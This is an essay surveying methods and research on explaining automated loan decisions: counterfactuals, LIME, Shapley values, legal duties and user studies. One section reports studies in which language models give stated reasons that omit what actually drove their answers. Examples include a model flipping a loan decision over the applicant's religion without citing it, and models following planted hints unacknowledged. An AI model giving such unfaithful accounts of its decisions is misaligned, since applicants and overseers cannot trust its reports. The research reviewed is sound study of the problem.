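A lender can learn a lot about a model by running it again on altered applications and comparing the results, without following what happens inside it. The EU's Court of Justice suggested that a company might provide this kind of information by stating how far different data would have changed a score.

Suppose the hypothetical lender has lost the documentation for its rule and can only run the program. It enters the refused application, with an income of 36, a debt of 12 and a credit history of 18 months, and gets a score of 12 again. Then it changes one figure at a time. The score reaches the required 20 when income rises to 44 or debt falls to 8. It stays at 12 for credit histories of 19 to 23 months, then rises to 24 at 24 months. The lender now knows three changes, any one of which would reverse the refusal.

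### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to be different for the decision to change. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed giving people such statements after every automated decision, favourable or not. In their example, a bank tells a loan applicant who earns £30,000 that an income of £45,000 would have been enough. They wanted explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it or get a better one next time, and argued that none of this requires revealing the model's internal logic, which can be complex even in a small neural network. One in their experiments had only three inputs but 941 weights.

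Many changes would reverse a refusal, including an income of a million euros, so they search for a small one. They look for the altered case x′ that minimises

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′).

Here x is the original case, f(x′) is the model's output for the altered case, and y′ is the output the person wants. For the loan, let 1 stand for approval and 0 for refusal, so y′ is 1. The squared term is large when f(x′) is far from y′, and d measures how far the altered case is from the original. λ sets how much the squared term counts relative to the distance. The search raises λ step by step until f(x′) is close enough to y′.

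Measuring distance is harder than it looks, because euros and months have no common scale. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing each change by how much that input usually varies:

d(x, x′) = the sum over all inputs k of |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ.

MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the median distance between people's values and the median value. If it is 10 for income, 4 for debt and 24 for credit history among the lender's customers, the three changes have distances of 8/10 = 0.8, 4/4 = 1 and 6/24 = 0.25. The smallest distance is for credit history, so the lender would tell the applicant to wait six months. Another lender with the same rule might have customers whose incomes vary more and whose credit histories are similar in length, with MADs of 16, 4 and 6. The distances would be 0.5, 1 and 1, so this lender would tell her to earn more.

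The explanation also depends on how the changes are added up. Summing absolute changes tends to produce explanations that alter only one or two inputs, which people can follow, while summing squared changes spreads the alteration across more inputs. With squared changes and no scaling, the suggested change would be for the applicant to raise her income to 37.6 and cut her debt to 8.8, which also gives exactly 20.

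The lender can try every combination of values for three inputs, but not for hundreds. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) distinguishes five types of counterfactual and finds that computing them exactly is generally intractable. In practice, developers settle for a good answer. Wachter and colleagues start their search from several random points, then either keep the best result or offer people several.

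They also tried the method on a network that predicted law students' grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance exam. When race could take only the two values in the data, one version of the search always changed Black students' race to white. This is evidence that race affected those predictions. But a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged doesn't show that race was irrelevant, because it describes only some of the facts the decision depended on.

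### Small changes and local faithfulness

The lender can also measure how sensitive the score is to each input, rather than look for a change that reverses the decision. Raising the applicant's income by 1 raises the score by 1, raising her debt by 1 lowers it by 2, and adding a month of credit history changes nothing. These slopes of +1, −2 and 0 are a simple feature attribution, a set of numbers that measure how much each input contributed.

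For larger models, developers often use LIME, a method that Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced. It works in four steps:

1. Generate many altered versions of the case.
2. Run the model on each of them.
3. Give more weight to the versions that are closest to the original.
4. Fit a simple formula, usually one with a few weighted inputs, to the model's outputs.

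The weights in the simple formula are the explanation. The explanation is locally faithful if the formula agrees with the model on cases near the one being explained. LIME measures this by taking the squared difference between the formula's output and the model's for each altered case, multiplying it by a weight for how close that case is to the original, and adding up the results. A total of zero means the two agree perfectly on the cases sampled.

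The slopes +1, −2 and 0 match the model exactly for applications close to the refused one, but they would mislead the applicant. She would conclude that her credit history doesn't matter, when waiting six months would get her the loan. If the lender widened the neighbourhood to include histories of 30 months, the fitted formula would give credit history a positive weight, but it would no longer match the model exactly, because a straight line can't reproduce a sudden jump. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a model may be so irregular, even close to the case, that no simple formula matches it closely. They suggest estimating the mismatch and showing it to the user.

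This method can show developers problems that a model's test accuracy does not reveal. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a model that sorted online posts into those about Christianity and those about atheism, with 94% accuracy on test data. LIME showed that the model relied on words such as "Posting", which belonged to the message headers. That word appeared in 22% of the training examples, almost all of them about atheism.

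### Shapley values

Shapley values, which come from cooperative game theory, divide the difference in output between the applicant's case and another case, called the baseline, among the inputs. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) describes a calculation that adds the inputs one at a time in random order. In the version with a single baseline, adding an input means switching it from the baseline's value to the applicant's. An input's Shapley value is the average change in output when it switches, over all possible orders.

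The baseline is an approved applicant with an income of 40, a debt of 10 and a history of 36 months. That applicant's score is 40 − 10 = 30, so the refused applicant's score is 18 points lower.

- Switching income from 40 to 36 costs 4 points in every order. Its value is −4.
- Switching debt from 10 to 12 costs 2 points if the history is still 36 months. If the history has already dropped to 18 months, it costs 4, because the rule then doubles debt. Each happens in half of the orders, so the average is −3.
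- Switching the history from 36 to 18 months costs 10 points if debt is still 10, and 12 points if debt has already risen to 12. The average is −11.

The three values add up to −18, as they always must. In general, the value of input i is the sum, over every set S of the other inputs, of

|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! × (v(S with i) − v(S)).

|S| is the number of inputs in S, n is the total number of inputs, and v(S) is the model's output when the inputs in S have the applicant's values and the rest have the baseline's. The fraction is the share of orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in S come before i.

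By this measure, credit history was by far the main reason for the refusal. But the lender could choose a different approved applicant as the baseline, one with the same income and debt as the first but a credit history of only 20 months, and so a score of 40 − 20 = 20. The baseline applicant's history and the refused applicant's would then both be below the 24-month limit, so credit history would get a value of 0, and income and debt would get −4 each.

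Supporters of Shapley values often cite a theorem that only this method has certain desirable properties, such as giving equal credit to inputs that play identical roles. Sundararajan and Najmi reply that the theorem doesn't single out one explanation, because the method can be applied to a model in many ways, with very different results. Some versions average over the training data instead of using a single baseline. When Sundararajan and Najmi applied one of these to a formula that predicted the progress of diabetes, it gave non-zero values to inputs the formula didn't use, because those inputs were correlated with ones it did. This could badly mislead a regulator looking for discrimination. A single baseline avoids the problem, but someone has to choose it. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) warns against the common practice of setting every input to zero,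 since the meaning of zero can be arbitrary.

### Accurate explanations that disagree

| Method | Income | Debt | Credit history | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single change that reverses the refusal | +8 | −4 | +6 months | Depends on how the lender measures distance |
| Slope for small changes | +1 | −2 | 0 | Debt |
| Shapley values, baseline history of 36 months | −4 | −3 | −11 | Credit history |
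| Shapley values, baseline history of 20 months | −4 | −4 | 0 | Income and debt equally |

Every number in the table is correct. The rows differ because they compare the applicant with different things: the nearest approved case, a slightly altered version of her own case, and two different approved applicants. The accuracy of an explanation therefore doesn't show that it names *the* main reason, and a lender can choose which reason to give while still being truthful.

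*The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) distinguishes two purposes for choosing which factors an explanation mentions. American credit notices give a short list of principal reasons so that people know what counted most against them, while counterfactuals are meant to show people what to do next. An explanation based on the factors that are easiest to change could therefore hide the fact that a decision depended mostly on something the person can't change, such as race.

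They also found that the advice in a counterfactual often rests on unchecked assumptions. One is that a change in an input corresponds to something a person can do. Suppose a lender tells someone that he could get a loan by earning 5,000 dollars more or by staying in his job for another six months. If getting a raise would take six months of gruelling work, he might as well wait. If he moves to a better-paid job instead, his income goes up but his length of employment goes back to zero, and the lender may refuse him again, which he wouldn't expect if he had been told only about income.

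Another assumption is that the data can show which changes are comparable. One lender's records might equate a year in a job with $5,000 of income and another's with $10,000, but neither figure measures how hard either change would be for a particular person. A lender also usually doesn't know what else is at stake. For example, staying in a job to qualify for credit is bad advice for someone who needs the health insurance that comes with a new one.

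The remaining assumptions concern the model. Lenders retrain credit models regularly, so the applicant might wait six months and find that the limit is now 30. Wachter and colleagues think the lender should treat its statement as a promise and grant the loan anyway. That seems fair to her, though lenders would probably want the promise to expire in case a recession made the old rule too generous. A model may also favour people with two to four years in a job over those with five, so that someone who overshoots the target is worse off. Most lenders also set an interest rate, so an applicant who follows the advice may qualify only for an expensive loan when a different change would have earned her a cheaper one.

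To give better advice, the lender would have to know more about the applicant's health, family and plans, which would invade her privacy. The lender could instead give her several counterfactuals and let her choose, but this would reveal more of the model. From the three in the example, a competitor could work out that the limit is 24 months and that debt counts double below it. Barocas and colleagues think lenders should at least have to disclose how they generate their explanations. They also suggest exploring a legal duty to explain in the recipient's interest, like the duty a lawyer owes a client.

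### When the explainer has something to hide

A lender that expects a complaint has less reason to pick the most revealing explanation than developers who want to repair a model. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) call the lender's situation adversarial and the developers' cooperative. They argue that explanations computed after the decision are useless or even harmful in adversarial situations.

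The hypothetical lender, for example, might prefer not to mention credit history at all, because counting debt double for people with short credit histories may hurt recent immigrants most. Without falsifying anything, it could report the slopes, in which credit history has a weight of zero, or choose the baseline with a history of 20 months.

Real models leave even more room for choosing an explanation. On a standard German credit dataset with 20 inputs, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each person. The choice of model also affects the explanation. When they generated counterfactuals for a typical person with one model and tried them on a second model that had reached the same decision, fewer than half worked. On a breast cancer dataset, the Shapley-based explanations of a model with 96% accuracy were hard to tell apart from those of the same type of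 model trained on random labels.

They conclude that complicated models have no single true reason for a decision, so an outside examiner can't show that a lender gave the wrong reason. An examiner who is allowed to query the model would do better to ignore the lender's explanations and test the model directly, for instance by comparing results across groups.

This is good advice for a regulator, but an individual applicant usually can't query the model thousands of times. A selective explanation may still help her if it is true, because she can hold a lender to its claim that an income of 44 would be enough. A regulator could also limit the lender's freedom by fixing the method and the baseline in advance, though the lender would still choose the model. The argument is therefore much stronger against using such explanations as evidence that a lender has behaved properly than against using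 them as practical advice.

### Models simple enough to read

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models* (2019), urged developers to use interpretable models when the stakes are high, rather than rely on explanations of opaque ones. One argument for this is that a lender who explains a black box with a short formula will sometimes give applicants a wrong account of their decision, unless the formula agrees with the black box on every case. If it does, the lender could use the formula and discard the black box.

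Being able to read a model doesn't settle which reason for a decision is the main one. The methods in the table disagree even about the lender's rule, which is very easy to read. But the lender can disclose such a rule in full, so the applicant doesn't have to rely on the reasons the lender selects. Bordt and colleagues expect readable models to be harder to manipulate for this kind of reason, though they knew of no research that had tested it.

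Buijsman found no clear trade-off between simplicity and accuracy in the studies he reviewed, although lower accuracy is the usual objection to simple models. Some of Bordt and colleagues' experiments support his finding. On a diabetes dataset, a linear formula performed about as well as a random forest, which combines many decision trees, and the two types of model had similarly low error rates on breast cancer data. Both datasets are small tables of numbers, so the results are weak evidence about models that read scans or free text. The datasets are more like ordinary lending data, where a lender can measure any loss of accuracy by training both types of model on the same records and comparing their errors.

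The two diabetes models agreed on 94% of cases, so for about six people in a hundred the result depended on which model the developers picked. If two credit models disagreed as often and were equally accurate, the lender would have little reason to decide those applications with the model that nobody can interpret.

Simple models can also become unreadable. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that nobody can take in a formula with hundreds or thousands of weighted inputs, even though each weight is visible. Górski's category of interpretable models therefore includes some that no applicant, and perhaps no loan officer, could use.

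### Language models that give their own reasons

A lender could instead give an application to a language model, ask for a decision and then ask for the reasons. The model would produce a fluent explanation at almost no cost, but that explanation is another output and may not match whatever produced the decision. Researchers check such explanations by changing the input and seeing how the model responds.

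In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) asked seven models for counterfactuals to their own predictions. In one task, the models predicted from age and education whether someone earned more than 50,000 dollars. The team first ran each model on all 1,920 combinations of age and education to learn which changes would alter its answer. When the team asked for any counterfactual, 97% of the suggested changes worked, but they were usually far larger than necessary. Only 36% worked when it asked for the smallest change that would alter the answer. In the loan example, this is like telling the applicant that an income of 90 would be enough, which is true but unhelpful, or that 38 would be enough, which is false.

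Larger models may do better. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, tested ten open-weight models on film reviews and short logical inferences. With each doubling in model size, the share of edits that changed the model's own answer rose by 12 percentage points. The researchers measured how much of the original text survived, but not whether a smaller edit would have been enough, so their results don't contradict the earlier ones. When a model was first asked to identify its key reasons, its edits looked more like a person's but changed its answer less often.

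A model may also cite a missing fact as its reason for rejecting an option. In *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, Rastogi (2026) added the missing fact to quiz questions with several possible answers and asked again. With three small models, the added fact changed the choice more often than an irrelevant sentence did, but with three others it had no clear effect. Sending in a document that a model's explanation called missing might therefore make no difference to an applicant's outcome.

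The most worrying results concern reasons that the models leave out. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, gave seven models synthetic loan, hiring and university admission cases, varying one detail at a time. In one pair of loan applications with identical finances, a single sentence about the applicant's religion reversed the decision of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. In one response the debt-to-income ratio was an insurmountable problem, while in the other the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed it. Neither response mentioned religion, so an applicant who read only the stated reasons would not have known that it played a part. Over 2,500 applications, the model approved people from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision flipped. Another language model wrote the variations,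 so some may have differed in more than the intended detail.

Many newer models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, which might reveal more. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, added misleading hints to exam questions, such as a professor's supposed opinion, and examined 10,506 cases in which 12 models followed the hint to a wrong answer. More than half of the final answers didn't acknowledge the hint. The reasoning usually did, but in 11.8% of cases neither the reasoning nor the answer mentioned it. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that a hint can shape the reasoning without appearing in it by name, so leaving it out doesn't prove that the reasoning is unfaithful. That is fair to the reasoning as a whole, but an applicant who needs to know whether her religion counted still couldn't tell from reasoning that doesn't mention it.

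The best evidence in favour of stated reasons comes from a different test. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, argue that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. They had five other language models make such predictions with and without the explanation, and calculated

(accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

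If the predictions are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the explanation provides 0.09/0.30, or 30%, of the possible improvement. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases on topics such as heart disease and income, the results ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations helped more than those other models wrote for the same answer, even when the other models were stronger. So stated reasons carry some information that outsiders can't easily guess.

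But in 5–15% of cases, the explanation led all five predictors to the wrong answer. For example, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it would not take active measures. When the team swapped the men and women, it swerved into the men. Small models misled the predictors most often, but among the leading commercial models there was no clear link between size and faithfulness.

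Some studies report much more hopeful conclusions than others, partly because they measure different things. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls faithfulness an open validation problem, because nobody can observe a model's decision process directly and the indirect tests can give conflicting results.

A lender can check its own letters before researchers settle this question. If a letter says that an income of 44 would have been enough, staff can enter 44 and run the model again. They should do this several times because a language model can give different outputs for the same input, as *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out. This check would catch false counterfactuals, but not factors that the letter leaves out. To find those, the lender would also have to vary details that no explanation mentions, as Arcuschin and colleagues did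 with religion.

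## How much detail should an explanation contain?

The lender must still decide how many numbers to include in its letter, even if they are all correct. When people explain things to each other, they leave out most of what they know, and *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2018) examines how they choose what to include. Miller surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science because most designers of explainable AI seemed to rely on their own intuitions about good explanations. In Miller's view, the experts who understand a model best are badly placed to judge what would be useful to everyone else.

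When people ask why something happened, they usually want to know why it happened instead of something else they had in mind, which Miller calls the foil. The applicant may wonder why the lender refused her but approved a colleague with the same income and debt and a ten-year credit history. The answer is her short credit history. If she is instead thinking of a friend who was approved with the same income and an equally short history but owes only 5,000 euros, the answer is her debt. When a lender chooses a baseline for Shapley values, it in effect chooses the foil for her.

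People also don't expect a complete list of causes. They pick one or two from a huge number, and biases influence the choice. They fit the explanation to what they think the listener already believes, as they would in any conversation. They also find causes more satisfying than probabilities. If the lender writes that borrowers with short histories default more often, the applicant will probably want to know why they do.

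These findings describe the explanations people are used to, which aren't always the ones that serve them best. A lender that chooses which reasons to give can hide an awkward one. People find statistics on loan defaults unsatisfying, but the applicant would need them to judge whether the 24-month limit is fair.

### Four letters about one refusal

*Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2013) uses two terms from logic to describe how an explanation can fall short. Soundness is how far each part of the explanation is true of the system, and completeness is how much of the system the explanation covers.

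An explanation can mention every input and still be unsound. Suppose the lender thinks doubling debt is too hard to follow, so it tells applicants that it subtracts debt from income, then takes off 10 points for a short history. This explanation includes all three inputs and gives the right verdict for the refused applicant, since 36 − 12 − 10 is 14, which is below the threshold of 20. But she would conclude that she has to cut her debt to 6,000 euros, when 8,000 would be enough.

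The lender could also stay sound and vary only how much it covers. Here are four letters it might send:

1. "We have decided not to grant you a loan."
2. "We have decided not to grant you a loan because your credit history is too short."
3. "Our records show an income of €36,000, debts of €12,000 and a credit history of 18 months. Your debts and your short history counted against you. We would have approved the loan if your income had been €44,000, your debts €8,000 or your history 24 months."
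4. "We subtract your debts from your income, in thousands of euros. If your credit history is shorter than 24 months, we subtract your debts twice. We require a score of 20. Yours is 36 − 2 × 12 = 12, because our records show a history of 18 months."

| Letter | Correcting data | Qualifying next time | Checking fairness | Appealing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Bare verdict | No help | No help | No help | She can object, but has nothing specific to object to |
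| 2. One main reason | She may suspect an error, but doesn't know what the file shows | She knows to wait, but not how long | She can see whether this one reason is acceptable | She can dispute one reason |
| 3. Reasons with counterfactuals | She can check all three figures | She has three ways to qualify | She sees the limit for her own case only | She can dispute the figures and ask why 24 months matters |
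| 4. Full rule | She can check all three figures | She can also work out combinations, such as an income of €40,000 with debts of €10,000 | She can see how the rule treats everyone, but not whom it refuses most often or why the lender adopted it | She can dispute the figures, the arithmetic and the rule |

The letters don't become steadily more useful as they get more detailed. An applicant whose credit bureau has lost a year of her records most needs the figure of 18 months. The lender could add it to the second letter in a few words, which would give her as good a chance of finding the mistake as the full rule would.

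The fourth letter is short only because the rule is short. A similar letter about a large neural network would be unreadable, and the EU's Court of Justice has held that a complex formula alone is not an adequate explanation.

Pamuk argues that the third kind of letter has a hidden drawback. A counterfactual tells the recipient what to do but not whether the reasons behind it are any good, so she has to take it on authority. This matters little when a lender tells her to wait six months, but much more in Pamuk's example of a child-protection system that tells parents what they must change to keep their child, which could include moving home or getting mental health treatment. The parents would have little choice but to obey, and no way to question the link between the instruction and the child's safety. Pamuk also objects to full technical disclosure, because it mostly gives power to AI experts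 from private companies.

### Vredenburgh's dilemma

In *The Right to Explanation*, Vredenburgh treats the difficulty of choosing how much detail to give as a threat to the right. A useful explanation has to be both true and intelligible. One that is simple enough for anyone to follow may omit factors that mattered, while one that includes every factor will be usable only by experts and people who can afford to hire them. Decision-makers could avoid this problem by tailoring each explanation to its recipient, but they would then have to collect extensive data about people, document the smallest details of each decision and pay someone to write it all up.

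Under her proposal, the institution states its high-level rules once, and an expert applies them to each person's case at no charge to that person. The earlier figures for the hypothetical lender give a rough idea of whether this would pay. Suppose the lender refuses 1,000 people, 30 of them by mistake, and that correcting a mistake is worth 2,000 euros to the applicant. Individually written explanations at 100 euros each would cost 100,000 euros and correct mistakes worth at most 60,000. If the lender instead publishes its rules, and 200 people take their files to an adviser at 50 euros a visit, the advice costs 10,000 euros. If those 200 include 20 of the 30 people refused by mistake, and the adviser finds every mistake, the corrections are worth 40,000 euros.

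But that assumes people with a mistake in their case are much more likely than others to ask for help. If they were no more likely, only six of them would ask, and the benefit would be 12,000 euros, barely more than the cost. To have a reason to ask, they need to see something in the letter that looks wrong. The published rule is the same for everyone, so it can't show them a mistake in their own case. The letter should therefore also state the data the lender used.

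The lender's software already has those data, so including them costs almost nothing. Cost is therefore a weaker objection to personalised explanations for automated decisions than for human ones, at least when personalising means filling in three figures. Vredenburgh similarly argues that software has made explanations of algorithms cheap. Advice that takes account of an applicant's health, job prospects and family would still be expensive.

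Vredenburgh would let an institution decide with a complex model and explain its decisions with simpler rules that roughly match the model. This gives up some of what Kulesza and colleagues call soundness, meaning how truthfully an explanation describes the model. If the rules disagreed with the model about 5% of refusals, those applicants would be shown rules they had satisfied. They could at least complain. An applicant whom the rules and the model would both refuse, but for different reasons, could not tell that the explanation was wrong and might spend a year fixing the wrong thing. Vredenburgh acknowledges the danger that people will think they understand a decision when they have only a misleading "pseudo-explanation". She relies mainly on experts to prevent this, but they can do so only if they have access to the model as well as the published rules.

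She also thinks that how personalised an explanation should be depends on the society. Where people with lower incomes need credit to get an education, mistakes in loan decisions do more damage, so applicants are owed more personalised explanations. If the government required banks to use several different scoring models, each applicant would depend less on any one of them, and a general description might be enough.

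### Experiments from 2013 to 2021

Kulesza and colleagues tested how soundness and completeness affect people's understanding. They built a music recommender from the listening habits of about 200,000 users of the website Last.fm. Seventeen people without a background in computer science listened to songs it had chosen for them, read explanations on paper and said why they thought it had picked each song. To vary soundness, the team described either the real model, which combined 100 decision trees, or a simpler imitation with a single tree or a single feature, such as loudness. To vary completeness, they changed how many similar listeners the explanations showed and whether the explanations included the system's confidence and an overview of how it worked.

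Participants given the most sound and most complete explanations got three of the four highest scores for understanding. Most of those given moderately sound and complete explanations scored near the bottom, though the team had expected moderate levels to work best. Completeness seemed to matter more than soundness. People given sound but incomplete explanations had some of the worst understanding, and the two groups with highly sound explanations expressed uncertainty about twice as often as the others. People given complete but oversimplified explanations understood the system fairly well but trusted the explanations least. One of them couldn't see why the system kept coming back to loudness.

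Some added information made little difference; only two participants mentioned the system's confidence, once each. Each group had only four or five people, so the scores are suggestive at best. Participants also spent up to two hours on the task and answered a researcher's questions after each song, so they probably studied the explanations much more closely than a loan applicant would read a letter.

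More detail didn't help in an experiment on trust. Kizilcec, in *How Much Information?* (2016), studied 103 people on an online course who had graded each other's essays. An algorithm adjusted the grades to correct for harsh and lenient graders. One group saw only their final grade. A second also got a short description of the adjustment and its purpose, and a third got that description plus their individual peer grades and how the algorithm had changed them. Everyone then answered questions that Kizilcec combined into a trust score from 0 to 6.

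| What people saw | Average trust, grade about as expected | Average trust, grade lower than expected |
|---|---|---|
| Final grade only | 4.18 | 3.02 |
| Grade and description of the adjustment | 3.70 | 3.72 |
| Grade, description and individual peer grades | 3.89 | 2.77 |

The description closed the gap in trust between satisfied and disappointed students, and the individual grades reopened it. Kizilcec concludes that designers should provide neither too little transparency nor too much. This is sound advice for a designer who wants people to trust a system, but doubtful advice for a lender. The individual grades were the only information a student could have used to argue that one grader had been unfair, and lower trust may have been a reasonable response to seeing them. A lender that followed the advice would leave out the figures applicants need to find mistakes.

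The largest experiments of this period involved people who use a model's predictions, as a loan officer does. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), by Goldstein, Hofman and colleagues, reports four experiments in which a total of 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. The model used either two or eight features of each apartment, and participants saw either its formula or only its prediction. The researchers made all the models predict the same prices, so any difference in behaviour came from how they presented the model.

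People who saw the formula with two features were better at guessing what the model would predict, but they were not significantly more likely to follow it when it was right. In the first two experiments, people who saw a formula were also worse at correcting the model's large mistakes about unusual apartments, such as one with three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The researchers suspected that the extra numbers had distracted people from noticing that the apartments were unusual. The fourth experiment supports this, because the disadvantage disappeared when a message pointed out that the apartment was unusual. The disadvantage also didn't appear in the third experiment, where people made their own estimate before seeing the model.

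This suggests that loan officers should read the file and form a view before they see the model's workings. It is less useful for deciding what to put in the applicant's letter, because she already knows her own circumstances and has one decision to think about instead of twelve apartments.

### Is a longer explanation a more detailed one?

*A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes a 2018 experiment by Narayanan and colleagues in which larger explanations slowed 100 participants and left them less satisfied. Newer studies suggest that an explanation's content matters more than its length.

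*When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026) analyzed real conversations with AI systems and found that the length of an answer alone did not consistently predict misunderstanding. In conversations about finance, the relationship between length and misunderstanding depended on the answer's style. Among hard-to-read answers, longer ones were associated with less misunderstanding, perhaps because they spelled out what shorter ones compressed. Whether densely packed or sparse answers did better changed at roughly 150 to 200 words. The study did not assign people to longer or shorter answers, so the difficulty of the questions could explain some of these results.

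*Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations* (2026) reports a similar result from an experiment on AI recommendations. Differences in word count did not predict whether people chose the more sustainable option. It mattered more whether the explanation described a benefit or mentioned what other people do. The explanations that left people's choices at chance averaged 29 and 34 words, so a lender can't use this result to choose between a one-page explanation and a five-page one.

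*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) found that longer explanations made people more confident in answers from two older language models, GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), people found the system both more complicated and more reliable after reading text explanations. A lender could therefore make a refusal more convincing just by writing a longer explanation.

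Many people may not read the extra text. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), participants failed an attention check inside the explanation, and they spent much less time on an explanation when the AI agreed with them. Texts and bar charts held their attention longer than highlighted words did and changed more minds, though not necessarily for the better.

Breaking a recommendation into parts is another way to add detail. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) compared a single piece of AI advice with separate advice for each type of data the system had used, and also tested adding a written explanation. People followed correct advice 74.6% of the time with explanations and 69.9% without, with no measurable drop in how often they overruled wrong advice. The paper nevertheless warns against concluding that the explanations helped people tell good advice from bad. Splitting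 up the advice, by contrast, made people less likely to overrule it when it was wrong.

Some people would rather see the evidence than read an explanation of it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* reports an experiment in which 208 crowdworkers checked facts with an AI system's help and could open the documents it had used. They overwhelmingly named the documents as the most useful source, whether or not they had also seen an explanation and whether or not the system was right. People who said they relied heavily on the system tended to use its explanations more, while the rest were more likely to open the documents. For a loan applicant, the equivalent of these documents would be her credit file.

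### What legal experts thought of loan explanations

State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025), in *The explanation dialogues*, asked legal experts whether standard explanation methods would satisfy the GDPR. The experts played an in-house legal consultant at a bank whose model, trained on German credit data, had refused a customer a loan. Of about thirty experts whom the team contacted, nine completed a questionnaire, and the team also held six interviews. The explanations came from widely used software:

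- a chart of Shapley values averaged across all customers
- charts of Shapley values for the one customer
- a table with two counterfactuals
- a pair of rules, one that led to the refusal and one that would have led to approval

All nine experts saw the chart for all customers and two of the other three types of explanation, and they liked the chart least. One wrote that it did not seem possible to "build up a coherent argument solely on this explanation". The counterfactuals did better. A small majority thought a customer could use them to contest the refusal, but most doubted that they would help anyone check whether the decision was lawful and fair. One expert thought they would make a customer happy without helping her assess the risk of discrimination. This fits the table of letters above, in which counterfactuals are more useful to an applicant who wants to qualify than to one who suspects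 unfairness.

The experts often found that the explanations were too hard to understand and gave too little information. One interviewee struggled despite having "read a paper or two" on the subject. When asked how they would combine the explanations, one participant wanted to give as much information as possible but acknowledged that this might make the result harder to interpret. Another preferred to use only a few methods. Several wanted plain text next to the charts. In two interviews, the experts also asked for a justification of the decision, which none of the four methods provides. Whether the model had been right about the customer made no noticeable difference to the experts.

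The opinions of nine experts can't establish what the GDPR requires, and State and colleagues don't suggest that they can. The team also designed the study before the judgment in Dun & Bradstreet Austria, so the experts didn't have the court's standard. They judged software output with short descriptions attached, whereas a bank would presumably have someone turn that output into a letter. The third letter above contains much the same information as the table of counterfactuals but is far easier to read.

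### Letting the recipient choose

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, starts from what people want to know. ICO's *What goes into an explanation?* distinguishes six types of explanation:

| Type | What it covers | What the lender might tell the applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Rationale | The reasons for the decision, in plain language | Her short history meant that her debt counted twice |
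| Responsibility | Who runs the system, and whom to contact for a human review | The name and phone number of the review team |
| Data | Which data the organisation used, and how | Her income, debt and credit history, and the bureau that supplied the last figure |
| Fairness | Steps taken to avoid bias, and whether the person received equitable treatment | Refusal rates for recent immigrants and other applicants with similar finances |
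| Safety and performance | How accurate, reliable and secure the system is | How often borrowers with her score have defaulted |
| Impact | How the organisation considers and monitors effects on people and society | What the lender knows about people it has refused |

Each of the ICO's six types of explanation can cover the process, meaning how the organisation built and manages the system, or the outcome, meaning what happened in one case. The ICO advises organisations to choose types according to the decision and the audience, since an auditor needs different detail from a customer. It doesn't expect them to give everyone all six.

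Except for the one that gives only the verdict, the letters about the loan mainly explain the rationale, and the last two add some data. None of the four gives the applicant anyone to contact. If she wants to appeal, a phone number might help her more than the full rule, although she would learn nothing about the model from it. But the list doesn't specify which types of explanation a particular applicant should get, or how much of each. A lender could follow the spirit of the list by sending a page on its commitment to fairness and still not mention the 18 months.

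The lender could avoid choosing for her by using a layered notice, which starts with a short explanation and lets the reader open more. An interviewee in State and colleagues' study suggested this, and Kulesza and colleagues had proposed something similar in 2013. The lender could send the third letter with a contact for human review and links to the full rule, its justification and the refusal rates.

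*How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?* (2026) describes a study with 32 people and a tool that recommended real estate. Participants read either a summary or a detailed account of the data behind the tool, all at once or in steps, and then wrote a critique of it. Those who read the detailed account in steps wrote the best critiques, and found the task about as demanding as those who read a summary did. Those who got all the detail at once didn't consistently do better than the summary groups. But people preferred the summaries, so a lender that chose its format from a customer survey might pick one that makes its decisions harder to criticise. The study had only about eight people in each group, and all of them had to write a critique, whereas a refused applicant can stop reading at any point.

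The first layer therefore matters most. In the music experiment, participants seldom turned to the overview of how the system worked, though half of those who did described the process correctly, a higher rate than for any other explanation. If a lender puts the applicant's data behind a link, many people with a mistake in their file will never see the mistake. Anyone who layers an explanation still has to decide what everyone should get without asking.

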